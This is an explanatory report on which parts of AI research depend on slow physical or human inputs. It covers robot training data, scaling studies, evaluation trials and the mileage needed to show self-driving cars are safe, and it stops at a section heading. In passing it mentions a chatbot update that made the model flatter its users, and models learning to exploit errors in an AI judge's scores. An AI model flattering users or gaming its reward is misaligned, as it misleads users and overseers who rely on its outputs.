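# The parts of AI research that depend on the physical world and on people

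## Which parts of AI research cannot run at software speed

AI research involves designing, training and testing AI systems, and nearly all of it happens on computers. To compare a new training method with an old one, a researcher writes a program, runs it and reads the score. AI systems have become good at writing programs, so companies now give them a growing share of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on its own work. According to these figures, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and the share of its research and development that they carried out on their own, with people overseeing the work only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March to 26% by August.

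Some parts of AI research cannot run at software speed. A robot arm moves only as fast as its motors allow. A person has to read two answers before saying which is better, a volunteer in a trial has to finish it, and people have to use a product for some time before certain faults show. The term *slow input* covers anything AI research needs that must come from the physical world or from people, and that a faster computer therefore cannot produce any sooner.

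### Experiments that are programs

Chan and colleagues argue that automation may well reach AI research before most other work, because the field is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the work as a cycle in which researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results, which lead to new ideas. Running an experiment keeps a biologist waiting, but in AI research it can be "as simple as running the code". Large experiments take more effort, since someone has to spread them efficiently over many machines and watch for signs of failure.

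*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of attempts to automate science, explains that automation has moved fastest in computational fields because their products are machine-readable, replayable and relatively easy to verify. A proposed change to how a model learns, for example, is a few lines of code. Another researcher or program can repeat the run with the same data and settings and get a test score with no further labour. Even in these fields, the survey finds current systems much better at searching, drafting and coding than at validating results or rejecting weak ones, so people still do the final checking.

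Wet-lab science, meaning work with real cells and chemicals, cannot run at software speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, estimates that growing bacteria or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human studies often take years, or decades if the outcome of interest is long-term. He thinks a large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce, because many experiments build on the results of earlier ones. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* agrees that slow experiments limit progress, and names faster experiments and better measurement tools as the things biology most needs.

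Laboratory robots remove part of the delay. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where machines mix powders past midnight with nobody present. This adds working hours, but the chemistry takes as long as before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists reaction rates among the physical delays that would limit even a very capable artificial scientist. Robots also cover only some procedures. Carroll (2026), in *for automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, points out that the leading automation services concentrate on the assays (laboratory tests) that make the most sense to scale.

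Computational research also involves waiting. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues note that digital researchers thinking at superhuman speed would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats months-long training and limited computing power for experiments as the two major obstacles to the disputed possibility of a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more hardware. More efficient algorithms can shorten training runs, so the rest of this section focuses on delays they cannot shorten, such as the eight weeks a volunteer spends in an eight-week trial.

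### How developers make a model, and where people come in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists in order several stages that a model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants goes through. In practice, the stages overlap and developers go back and forth between them.

Developers first collect and clean the training data. The model then goes through *pretraining*, learning to predict a very large body of text, images or other records. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody has to teach the model by hand during that time, because people made their contribution earlier by writing the text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images for one model, Claude Opus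 5. The material came from public repositories, Anthropic's web crawler, licensed and other private collections, physical texts that the company acquired, and synthetic data that other AI models generated.

Most of these authors were not writing for AI developers. Their work took decades, but it already existed, so developers could copy it quickly for pretraining. Each document provides that speedup only once, and new human writing arrives only as fast as people write. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. There are also skills that people never wrote down in any quantity. The Claude Opus 5 summary lists no video or audio in the training data, and a robot needs records of forces and movements that crawlers will not find on the web.

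*Post-training* comes next and shapes how the model behaves. People write demonstrations of good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare pairs of outputs and record which they prefer. Collecting these records, called *preference data*, is slow, but developers use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts people's preferences and can score millions of outputs automatically. The International AI Safety Report describes post-training as highly labour-intensive and only moderately demanding of computing power, and adds that synthetic data is reducing the labour. Its description of the computing power is already out of date. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have over the past year begun to match or overtake general pretraining in the computing power they use.

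Much of that computing power goes into training models by trial and error. In a *reinforcement learning environment*, a model repeatedly attempts a task, receives an automatic score and adjusts. The score can come from running tests on the model's code, or from checking its solution to a mathematics problem against a known answer. People have to devise the task and make sure the score rewards the right thing, though AI systems increasingly help with both. After that, the training runs at software speed, unless the score depends on a real-world result, such as whether a compound kills a bacterium. Each attempt then has to wait for that result.

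Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, doubts that scores capture the hard part of this work. His 2025 article *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, describes post-training as a messy business of looking through data, forming intuitions and merging many partly trained versions of a model. His example of how it goes wrong is the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. He doubted that AI supervision could catch such a change, which people notice as a matter of tone. Models have improved a good deal since he wrote this, but a person may still be needed to judge tone in an experiment that otherwise consists entirely of code.

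*Evaluation* runs alongside training and continues after it. Many tests are automatic, but others need a *human baseline*, a measure of human performance such as the time an expert takes to finish a task, and some need people to try the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document of test results released with the model, describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour. It also describes attacks by outside testers, a live bounty for breaking the model's defences, and reports from people who used it in a pilot.

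The developer then releases the model in a product and collects a *deployment signal*, information that appears only when users or live systems interact with the model. Developers feed some of it back into training. Anthropic's summary mentions ratings and bug reports, conversations and coding sessions that users have agreed to share, and data from employees who work with internal versions. Some of this information takes months to collect, because a fault that appears only in someone's second month of use can't be found before then.

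### Latency and throughput

Slow inputs are limited by both latency and throughput, and spending more money improves only throughput. *Latency* is the time between requesting a piece of data or evidence and receiving it. *Throughput* is the amount obtained per month, which more people or machines can increase.

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and each takes three minutes, for a total of 5,000 hours of work. One annotator working 40 hours a week would need 125 weeks, while a thousand annotators would need five hours each. Adding annotators shortens the job because only throughput limits it. Now suppose the developer wants to know how eight weeks with an AI tutor affects what students learn. A study of a thousand students gives a more precise answer than a study of fifty and can reveal a smaller effect, but it still takes at least eight weeks.

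Both quantities fit in a rough formula. If a project needs *k* rounds of evidence, one after another, and each round has latency *L* and calls for *n* pieces of data at throughput *R*, then the total time is about

*T* = *k* × (*L* + *n*/*R*).

Spending more raises *R* and shrinks the last term towards zero, leaving *k* × *L*. Six eight-week trials run one after another take at least 48 weeks, whereas six independent trials can run in parallel and finish in eight. The total time therefore depends heavily on how many rounds have to wait for earlier ones. Although Amodei stresses the pace of cells and animals, he believes that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent enough to pursue in parallel.

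### Three ways round a slow input

Researchers facing a slow input usually try one of three things.

Researchers can simulate robots and people. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times in an hour without breaking anything, and a *simulated user*, a model that plays the part of a person, replies at once. Genewein and colleagues observe that wherever a good enough simulator exists, the amount of simulated data grows with computing power. The difficulty is making the simulator good enough. A robot that learns in a simulator with the wrong friction learns the wrong grip, and researchers need a real robot to discover the error.

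Developers can let an AI supply the judgement. A reward model already does this, and a developer can go further by having a general-purpose model compare the answers without a human rater. This cuts the wait from days to seconds, but the model being trained also learns the AI judge's errors and may learn to exploit them. Genewein and colleagues list AI help with human feedback as a partial remedy for what they call the evaluation problem, the lack of a feedback method that scales quickly and still works on systems more capable than people. They regard doing this generally and safely as an open problem.

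Or they can *learn more from each example*. *Sample efficiency* is the technical term for how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Something similar is possible with experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests running many complicated tests at once and accepting results that are hard to interpret. This suits a mind that can easily do extra thinking but loses a lot by waiting. In the formula, learning more from each example lowers *n*, and sometimes *k*, but doesn't change *L*. A perfect substitute for the slow input, whether a simulator or an AI judge, would remove *L* too.

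Another proposal on the same page is to look for a faster test that is about as reliable as the slow one, and Amodei expects that scientists might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals. Both approaches resemble simulation because they substitute an easier system for the one of interest, and somebody has to check that the two agree.

Nine cases each test at least one of these remedies: robot learning, self-driving cars, human preference data, expert demonstrations and training environments, skills such as negotiation and persuasion, trials that time software developers, a laboratory trial with novices, signals from products in use, and the human judges and participants in alignment research.

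### Capability and alignment

Two questions apply to every case: how much does progress in *capability* depend on slow inputs, and how much does progress in *alignment* depend on them? Capability is what AI systems can do. Alignment means getting systems to act as their developers and users intend, and finding out whether they do.

Some inputs serve both capability and alignment research. A record that a person preferred one answer to another can make an assistant more useful and also steer it away from harmful advice. Other inputs mostly serve one, as hours of robot movement do for capability. Experiments on *scalable oversight*, methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably check unaided, are mainly for alignment, and many of them need people to do the judging.

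Whether training a model requires people is a separate question from whether evaluating it does, even for a single product. A developer might stop using human raters to train a coding model, because automatic tests can score the code, but still need people to find out whether the model's explanations of the code mislead the programmers who read them.

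## Robot learning: collecting physical data by the hour

A robot that folds laundry has to keep turning camera images into joint movements. Most current robots learn this from recordings of people performing tasks, and each hour of recording takes an hour of somebody's time. After training, researchers need more time to test the new model on a real robot. Both delays mainly affect capability research.

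### What a robot learns from

In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) uses the example of a person steering two robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass while cameras and joint sensors record the process. Each training example is a single moment from the recording, containing the camera images, the angle of each joint, often a written instruction, and the movement that came next. During training, the model receives everything except the movement, which it has to predict. A program then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and the recorded movement. This is called *imitation learning*, and its simplest form, copying recorded movements, is *behavioural cloning*. At 30 frames a second, one minute of recording contains 1,800 moments, although neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

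Training produces a *policy*, a program that uses what the robot senses to choose its next command. Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models*. Their developers start with a model that can already interpret images and text, then train it further to produce movements.

Behavioural cloning needs a lot of data partly because small errors add up. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, gives the example of a gripper that drifts slightly off an object. If no demonstration covers that position, the policy may not produce a good movement. A person can watch the robot, take over when it errs and record the correction, but collecting data this way also happens in real time.

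Robotics has no public stock of examples comparable to the text that language models learn from. Potter, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, puts that text at about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible material. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, some of them simulated, into 6,692 hours of recorded action. One robot running day and night would produce that much in about nine months. Web video of people cooking and repairing things can't simply fill the gap, because it contains no joint angles or grip forces.

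Recordings from one robot also help less on another. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Nvidia's robot model GR00T N1.6 on four robot designs. The model completed 14% of attempts on one design, the Galaxea R1Pro, and between 3% and 6% on the others. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of Galaxea data in the model's pretraining.

### Ways of collecting the data

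The long-established method is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through a task while software records every movement. The recordings fit the robot's abilities exactly, since the robot made the movements. But every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the gripper touches, which makes their movements clumsy, and Potter believes only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the electronics company Xiaomi's robotics team, adds that such recordings tend to cover a narrow range of tasks and places. A hundred robots, each recording 40 hours a week, would need five weeks to gather 20,000 hours, and only more robots and operators could shorten that. Yang reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, an article for CNN, that China has announced at least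 60 robot training centres.

A robot can also practise alone. It attempts a task, a sensor or program judges the result, and the attempt becomes training data. Luo and colleagues trace this method back to 2016 work by Pinto and Gupta, in which a robot learned from tens of thousands of real grasps. Practice can be quick when the task is narrow. A system called ConRFT averaged 96.3% success on eight real tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of practice.

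A robot practising alone mostly records what it can already do. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mirchandani and others in which data collected this way brought modest gains that levelled off and sometimes reversed over two to four rounds of collection. On two of the tasks, human demonstrations helped more when they began from situations in which the robot had failed, but letting the robot practise from those situations brought no comparable benefit. The robot could find the difficult situations by itself but needed a person to show it the right movement.

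Hand-held grippers let people record data without a robot. A person does ordinary tasks using a device shaped like a robot's gripper, with a camera to capture the scene. Xiaomi's team trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. Labelling them by hand would have been impractical, so the team had an AI model describe every clip, which took about two weeks. This removed most of the human labour from labelling, but people still had to perform the movements. The recordings contain no robot arm. To teach the model how real arms move and how people phrase instructions, the team then trained it on about 10,000 more hours of data, over 7,200 of them from its own robots.

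Recording people using their bare hands is cheaper still. *Egocentric video* is first-person video from a camera on the head or body. Yang reports that it requires only a phone or small camera and a wage of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. Software then has to work out the movements from the images. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia and two American universities, tracked 21 points on each hand and converted their positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. These estimates are noisy, and a camera on the head can miss the exact moment when a finger touches an object. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that developers now ask for footage from the wrist for this reason. The founder of Objectways, a company that collects egocentric video, told Yang that only about half of the submitted footage is usable.

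Simulation needs neither a robot nor a person for each hour of data. Luo and colleagues describe DrEureka, in which an AI model writes many versions of the scoring rule for a task and tests them in simulation before a real robot runs the resulting policy. Yang notes that simulation is generally less effective for handling physical objects, such as picking up a glass. Wu and colleagues' model completed 87% of attempts in a simulated benchmark with varied scenes and 17% in their real-world benchmark. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so simulation error doesn't account for the whole gap, but anyone who had only the simulated score would badly overestimate the robot's real-world performance.

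A *world model* is a simulator that a computer learns from recordings. Given the current scene and a proposed action, it predicts what the scene will look like next. Zholus and colleagues use one for planning. Their program simulates many sequences of actions, compares each predicted result with a picture of the goal, and chooses the sequence with the closest match. They trained versions ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and found that prediction error fell predictably as they used more computing power. A real robot arm also became better at grasping, lifting and placing objects as the model grew. Developers can therefore gain some robot skill by using more computing power, although the models still needed thousands of hours of robot recordings.

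A policy trained inside a world model can adapt to small errors in the model's predictions. Luo and colleagues cite PlayWorld, a system in which this happened during long training. The reward inside the model kept rising while success on the real robot fell, and only new trials on hardware could reveal the decline.

### What more hours buy

Three studies from 2026 measured the effect of adding training data. Wu and colleagues trained their model, LingBot-VLA, on teleoperated recordings from nine designs of two-armed robot. As they increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, the success rate on 25 tasks kept rising, with no sign of levelling off. But on their full benchmark of 100 tasks, the finished model completed only 17% of attempts, against 13% for its best competitor, even though each model had received 130 demonstrations of every task.

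Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with first-person video. They pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and then trained each on teleoperated demonstrations of the test tasks, 100 for most of them. The robot had to roll up a T-shirt, sort cards, move fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap and transfer liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000.

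They also used recordings of people to reduce, though not eliminate, the robot data needed for a new task. After the video stage, they trained the model on 344 tabletop tasks that people and robots had performed in matching scenes, with about 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot recordings. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding 88% of the time. It succeeded 55% of the time at unscrewing water bottles. Models that had skipped either the video stage or the training on matching scenes failed.

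Xiaomi's team varied both the amount of training data and the size of the model. It trained the model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, because it didn't have enough computing power to run the test on the full 100,000 hours. With more data, the model made smaller errors in predicting movements on unseen recordings. Increasing the model from 2 to 10 billion parameters on the same recordings also reduced the error, but by less. The team concluded that the amount of data was the main bottleneck. If so, a developer with plenty of chips but few recordings can't make up for the missing data with a larger model.

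All three comparisons stop at around 20,000 hours, so they are weak evidence about what a million or a billion hours would do. Zheng and colleagues fitted their prediction error with the formula

*error* = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*),

where *D* is the amount of video. They define *D* in hours, but the formula gives sensible values only if it means thousands of hours, since otherwise the error would drop below zero at about 3,000 hours. On that reading, each doubling of the data removes about 0.002 from an error that starts at 0.024 and reaches 0.015 at 20,000 hours. The line would hit zero at roughly three million hours. Real error can't do that, so the curve has to flatten before then.

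Fine work may be much more expensive in data. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to insert a peg into a hole and varied the gap between them. They found that the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate follows

log(*N*) = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*,

where *P* is the permitted error in millimetres, *c* is the finest precision the whole system can reach, and *m* and *n* are constants. As *P* approaches *c*, the denominator shrinks towards zero and *N* explodes. With base-2 logarithms, which make the paper's fitted values consistent with one another, 90% success needs about 2,300 demonstrations for a 10-millimetre gap and about 300,000 for a 5-millimetre gap. The larger number is far beyond anything they ran and only illustrates the steepness of the curve.

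The limit *c* was 2.35 millimetres in the standard setup. It rose to 3.85 when Xu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, and fell to 1.27 when the demonstrations showed one direct insertion without hesitant corrections. Better sensors and cleaner demonstrations can therefore lower the limit, while more hours of data can't. All the experiments were simulated, with programs as demonstrators, and Xu and colleagues still want to test the law on physical robots.

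### How long a billion hours takes

Micro1, a company that sells egocentric video, told Yang that about 4,000 people in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours a month, or about 40 hours each. Arian Sadeghi, its vice president of robotics data, says this is nowhere near enough and that robots probably need "billions of hours". He has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and none of the scaling studies supports a figure of that size. The figure is still useful for working out how fast the supply could grow.

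Collecting one billion hours at 160,000 hours a month would take about 520 years. Ten million contributors filming ten hours a week would produce 100 million hours a week and finish in ten weeks. Only the throughput *R* differs between the two cases in the previous section's formula for total time.

Ten million people is 2,500 times Micro1's workforce, but supply is growing quickly. Yang's article appeared in April 2026, and in November Shao reported that another company, Memories.ai, claimed to have recorded more than one million hours in the first month of its platform's trial. At that rate, recording a billion hours would take 83 years. The company aims for more than 10 million hours by March 2027.

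Wages for a billion hours would total $5 billion to $20 billion at the rates Yang reports, or twice that if half the footage is unusable. Cheap footage from one region can't fully replace footage from another, because kitchens and tools differ. Some buyers pay more for recordings from American homes because they expect to sell their first household robots in the United States, where wages can be triple those in India or Vietnam.

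### Testing on a real robot

After collecting data, researchers have to wait again while they test whether each new policy works better than the last. Luo and colleagues list what every physical attempt involves: robot time, supervision, wear on the machine, and a *reset*, which means putting the scene back as it was. After a failed attempt at pouring, for example, somebody has to refill the pitcher and dry the table.

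Wu and colleagues ran 22,500 trials on 25 robots to benchmark LingBot-VLA against three other models, allowing up to three minutes per trial. If every trial had used the full time, each robot would have worked for 45 hours, not counting resets. Many trials ended sooner because three failures in a row stopped them.

Most studies run far fewer trials. Zheng and colleagues trained each model twice and usually gave each copy ten attempts at a task. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need roughly 290 attempts with each policy to reliably distinguish one that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. At three minutes an attempt, all these attempts would take one robot 29 hours, or ten robots about three hours, not counting resets. Alexander Verl of the International Federation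 of Robotics told Yang that robots now fold T-shirts successfully about 70 or 80% of the time, while those in controlled factory settings complete their tasks 99.9% of the time.

Better methods can reduce the work of evaluating robot policies. Luo and colleagues describe AnyRank, which runs more trials on policies that are hard to tell apart and needs up to 50% fewer trials than earlier rigorous ranking methods. Another system, AutoEval, resets the scene and judges success automatically. But automatic judges make mistakes. On a test of 2,197 recorded attempts, the best of 13 AI judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

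Researchers may be able to save time by predicting success from recordings instead of running the robot. Zheng and colleagues found that error on unseen human video closely tracked performance on the real robot, and Zholus and colleagues report a strong link between their world model's prediction error and success at planning. But Xu and colleagues found that error in predicted movements did not always match task success, so they counted successes instead. The evidence supports using prediction error to discard weak candidates when the models have similar designs, but gives much less reason to skip real trials of whichever model remains.

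### Robots that improve themselves

An AI system that ran robot research on its own would face the same waits. In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish a robot that gets better at a task, such as grasping, through practice from a system that improves how it learns. The second kind of system might detect that it lacks recordings of slipping objects, change how it collects data and use the new method from then on. To show that the change helped, researchers must compare the old and new processes using identical learners with the same starting point and equal resources.

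Luo and colleagues found strong evidence that real robots improve with experience, and some controlled evidence that a better learning procedure helps. They found no physical experiment that isolated a gain from a system improving its own method of improvement. Software researchers can run such comparisons because automatic tests let them judge each candidate with little time or effort. A robot's record of which changes worked grows slowly because each entry requires at least one round of learning and physical trials.

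In their account, four things can stop a robot's gains from building up. New experience may not contain what the learner still needs. The rest of the robot may be unable to use what one part has learned. A fix may stop working once the gripper wears down or is replaced. Practice may become too dangerous or expensive to continue, and restoring an earlier version of the software won't repair a broken object.

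More robots speed up the loop, but with diminishing returns. In ENPIRE, a project that Luo and colleagues cite, AI coding agents rewrite a robot's training program after watching real trials. Using eight agents and eight robots instead of one of each cut the time to learn to push a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two, and the time to learn to insert a pin from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. But the robots spent more of their time idle, and the agents' computing use grew faster than the number of robots.

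Sometimes the model is slower than the robot's body. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that Luo and colleagues discuss, the model's deliberation took up about 90% of each run on a real humanoid robot, and one trial took over an hour. Faster models would shorten that wait considerably, but the speed of the motors would then become the limit. In the same evaluation, overheating and safety stops ended trials on other robots.

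### Money and time

With human video, the main limit on collecting data may now be money rather than time. A company with enough money can collect millions of hours within months, and the work of Zheng and colleagues suggests that such video can replace much of the robot data. Puneet Jindal, who runs a company that collects and labels such data, told Yang that developers should prioritise human video for the next three years, after which better simulation or converted web video might take over. He also said that even robotics labs don't know what data they will need in 12 months. If their requirements change, they have to collect data again, so *k* in the formula rises even when each round is quick. A learning method that needed fewer examples would reduce the cost, but developers can't count on having one.

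The opposing view is that robots need a different kind of data. Rutav Shah, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yang that robots lack the intuition about force, friction and uncertainty that people acquire over a lifetime. A video of someone picking up an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Information about force also matters for learning from mistakes. Luo and colleagues point out that force measurements might show whether a grasp failed because the hand was in the wrong position or because the object slipped, which a simple failure label may not.

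Developers could also solve part of this by paying for gloves that measure pressure and giving them to contributors. Data on rare failures is harder to buy. These failures depend on the robot's own body and mistakes, so film of a skilled person may never show them, and some appear only after a gripper has worn down or a robot has entered an unusual home. Rajalingam, the founder of Objectways, worries about a cleaning robot mistaking a baby for a doll. More video can make that mistake less likely, but developers must run robots under supervision for a long time to measure how often it still happens, a problem that makers of self-driving cars have faced for years.

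## Self-driving cars: the miles needed to show that a system is safe

A self-driving car can be safer than human drivers for years before anyone can show that it is. Training one requires recordings of driving, much as robot learning requires recordings of hands at work. In the United States, about one person dies in a crash for every 92 million miles that people drive. To show that a self-driving car rarely kills people, testers must therefore run it for so many miles that an average human driver would probably have killed someone over the same distance.

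### Counting miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles a tester would need. They began with the easiest case, a car that has no fatal crash during the test. If *r* is the chance of a death per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To be 95% confident that the car's death rate is below *r*, the tester has to drive until a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

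*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

A clean record of that length shows only that the car is probably no worse than the average driver. If the car does have fatal crashes, but fewer than people do, the tester has to separate a real improvement from luck. For a car that is better by a fraction *A* than a human rate *h*, Kalra and Paddock's formula simplifies to

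*n* = (1 − *A*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (*A*² × *h*).

The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For a 20% improvement, *n* is about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better car about 99. A count of 99 commonly varies by ten in either direction by chance, so a shorter test could easily miss the difference. Even a test with a 50% chance of missing it would need 5 billion miles.

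Injuries are much more common than deaths, so tests based on them need far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the first test, and 161 million miles could show a 20% improvement.

More cars would shorten any of these tests. Ten thousand of them could drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But they would share the roads with other people before anyone knew how dangerous they were. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone.

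### Waymo's record

Most of the evidence since then comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver in the car. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet is adding about 50 million miles every three months.

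The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

In the most serious category, this amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. All the figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

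To calculate the human rates, Waymo's researchers divide the number of passenger vehicles in police crash records by the miles people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, they also adjust for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two comparisons aren't adjusted for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

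Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which could lower their injury count because nobody is inside to be hurt. The company answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes.

The method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and found that Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of 11 crash types. The gains vary by crash type. In the June 2026 data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169.

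Kusano's paper is Waymo's own research. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an independent check and handles unreported crashes differently. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Even counting doubtful cases, they judged that this was true of only 22% of the 736 crashes they kept.

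For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS compared the cars with drivers across each whole urban area and, unlike Waymo, did not give busy districts extra weight. This may explain part of the weaker result in San Francisco.

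Both comparisons use an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. A direct comparison with sober drivers is difficult because nobody has good records of how many miles they drive. Insurance claims allow a partial comparison, with people driving newer cars that have better safety features. Waymo reports that in a study with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers over 25 million miles.

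### Deaths remain unproven

Waymo has now driven enough miles to support a strong claim about injuries on city streets, but not yet about deaths. The company says it has not driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths. At the national rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required by the simplest test.

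Teoh and colleagues found no report of a fatal crash involving any company's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safe, because an average human driver would have a 58% chance of covering Waymo's 50 million miles without a death.

The time needed to show that Waymo's cars are safer depends on how much safer they are. If they reduce deaths by 80%, in line with the injury figures, about 580 million miles in total would give an 80% chance of showing that they beat the national average. At its present pace, the fleet would reach that distance around the end of 2027. If the reduction is only 20%, it would take more than 50 years at the same pace. Both estimates assume that the national death rate from 2013 applies to the streets where Waymo drives. Kalra and Paddock warn that the human rate is itself uncertain and changes over time, having fallen from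 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

Waymo's record also provides little evidence of safety on freeways or in snow, because Waymo has few freeway miles and its cities in this comparison get little snow. Nor does the record show that other companies' cars are safe. Their crash reports are public but their mileage mostly isn't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### When the software changes

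All of this arithmetic assumes that the car's *r* stays fixed, but a software update can change it. An update might make the car better at spotting cyclists but worse at judging a gap in traffic, and miles that the old version drove can't reveal the new mistake.

Waymo combines its miles across all versions of its software and hardware because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group, and because recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Safety researchers have long pooled data on several manufacturers' versions of automatic braking in a similar way. Pooled data can show whether Waymo's cars have so far been safer than people, but not whether next month's version is at least as safe as the last, which someone deciding whether to release it needs to know.

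The safer a system already is, the longer it takes to find out from crashes whether an update has made it more dangerous. Waymo has about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If an update doubled this rate, the company would need roughly 800 million miles, or four years at its current pace, for an 80% chance of noticing. A doubling of all injury crashes would show up after about 13 million miles, which the fleet drives in three to four weeks. Developers can therefore catch an update that makes common crashes more frequent. If an update made rare crashes more frequent, they would probably replace it with a newer version long before the crash count revealed the problem.

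For this reason Waymo uses a *safety case* rather than crash counts to approve an update. A safety case is a structured argument that combines test results with an analysis of possible hazards. Waymo then checks crash records to see whether the process worked.

### Substitutes for miles

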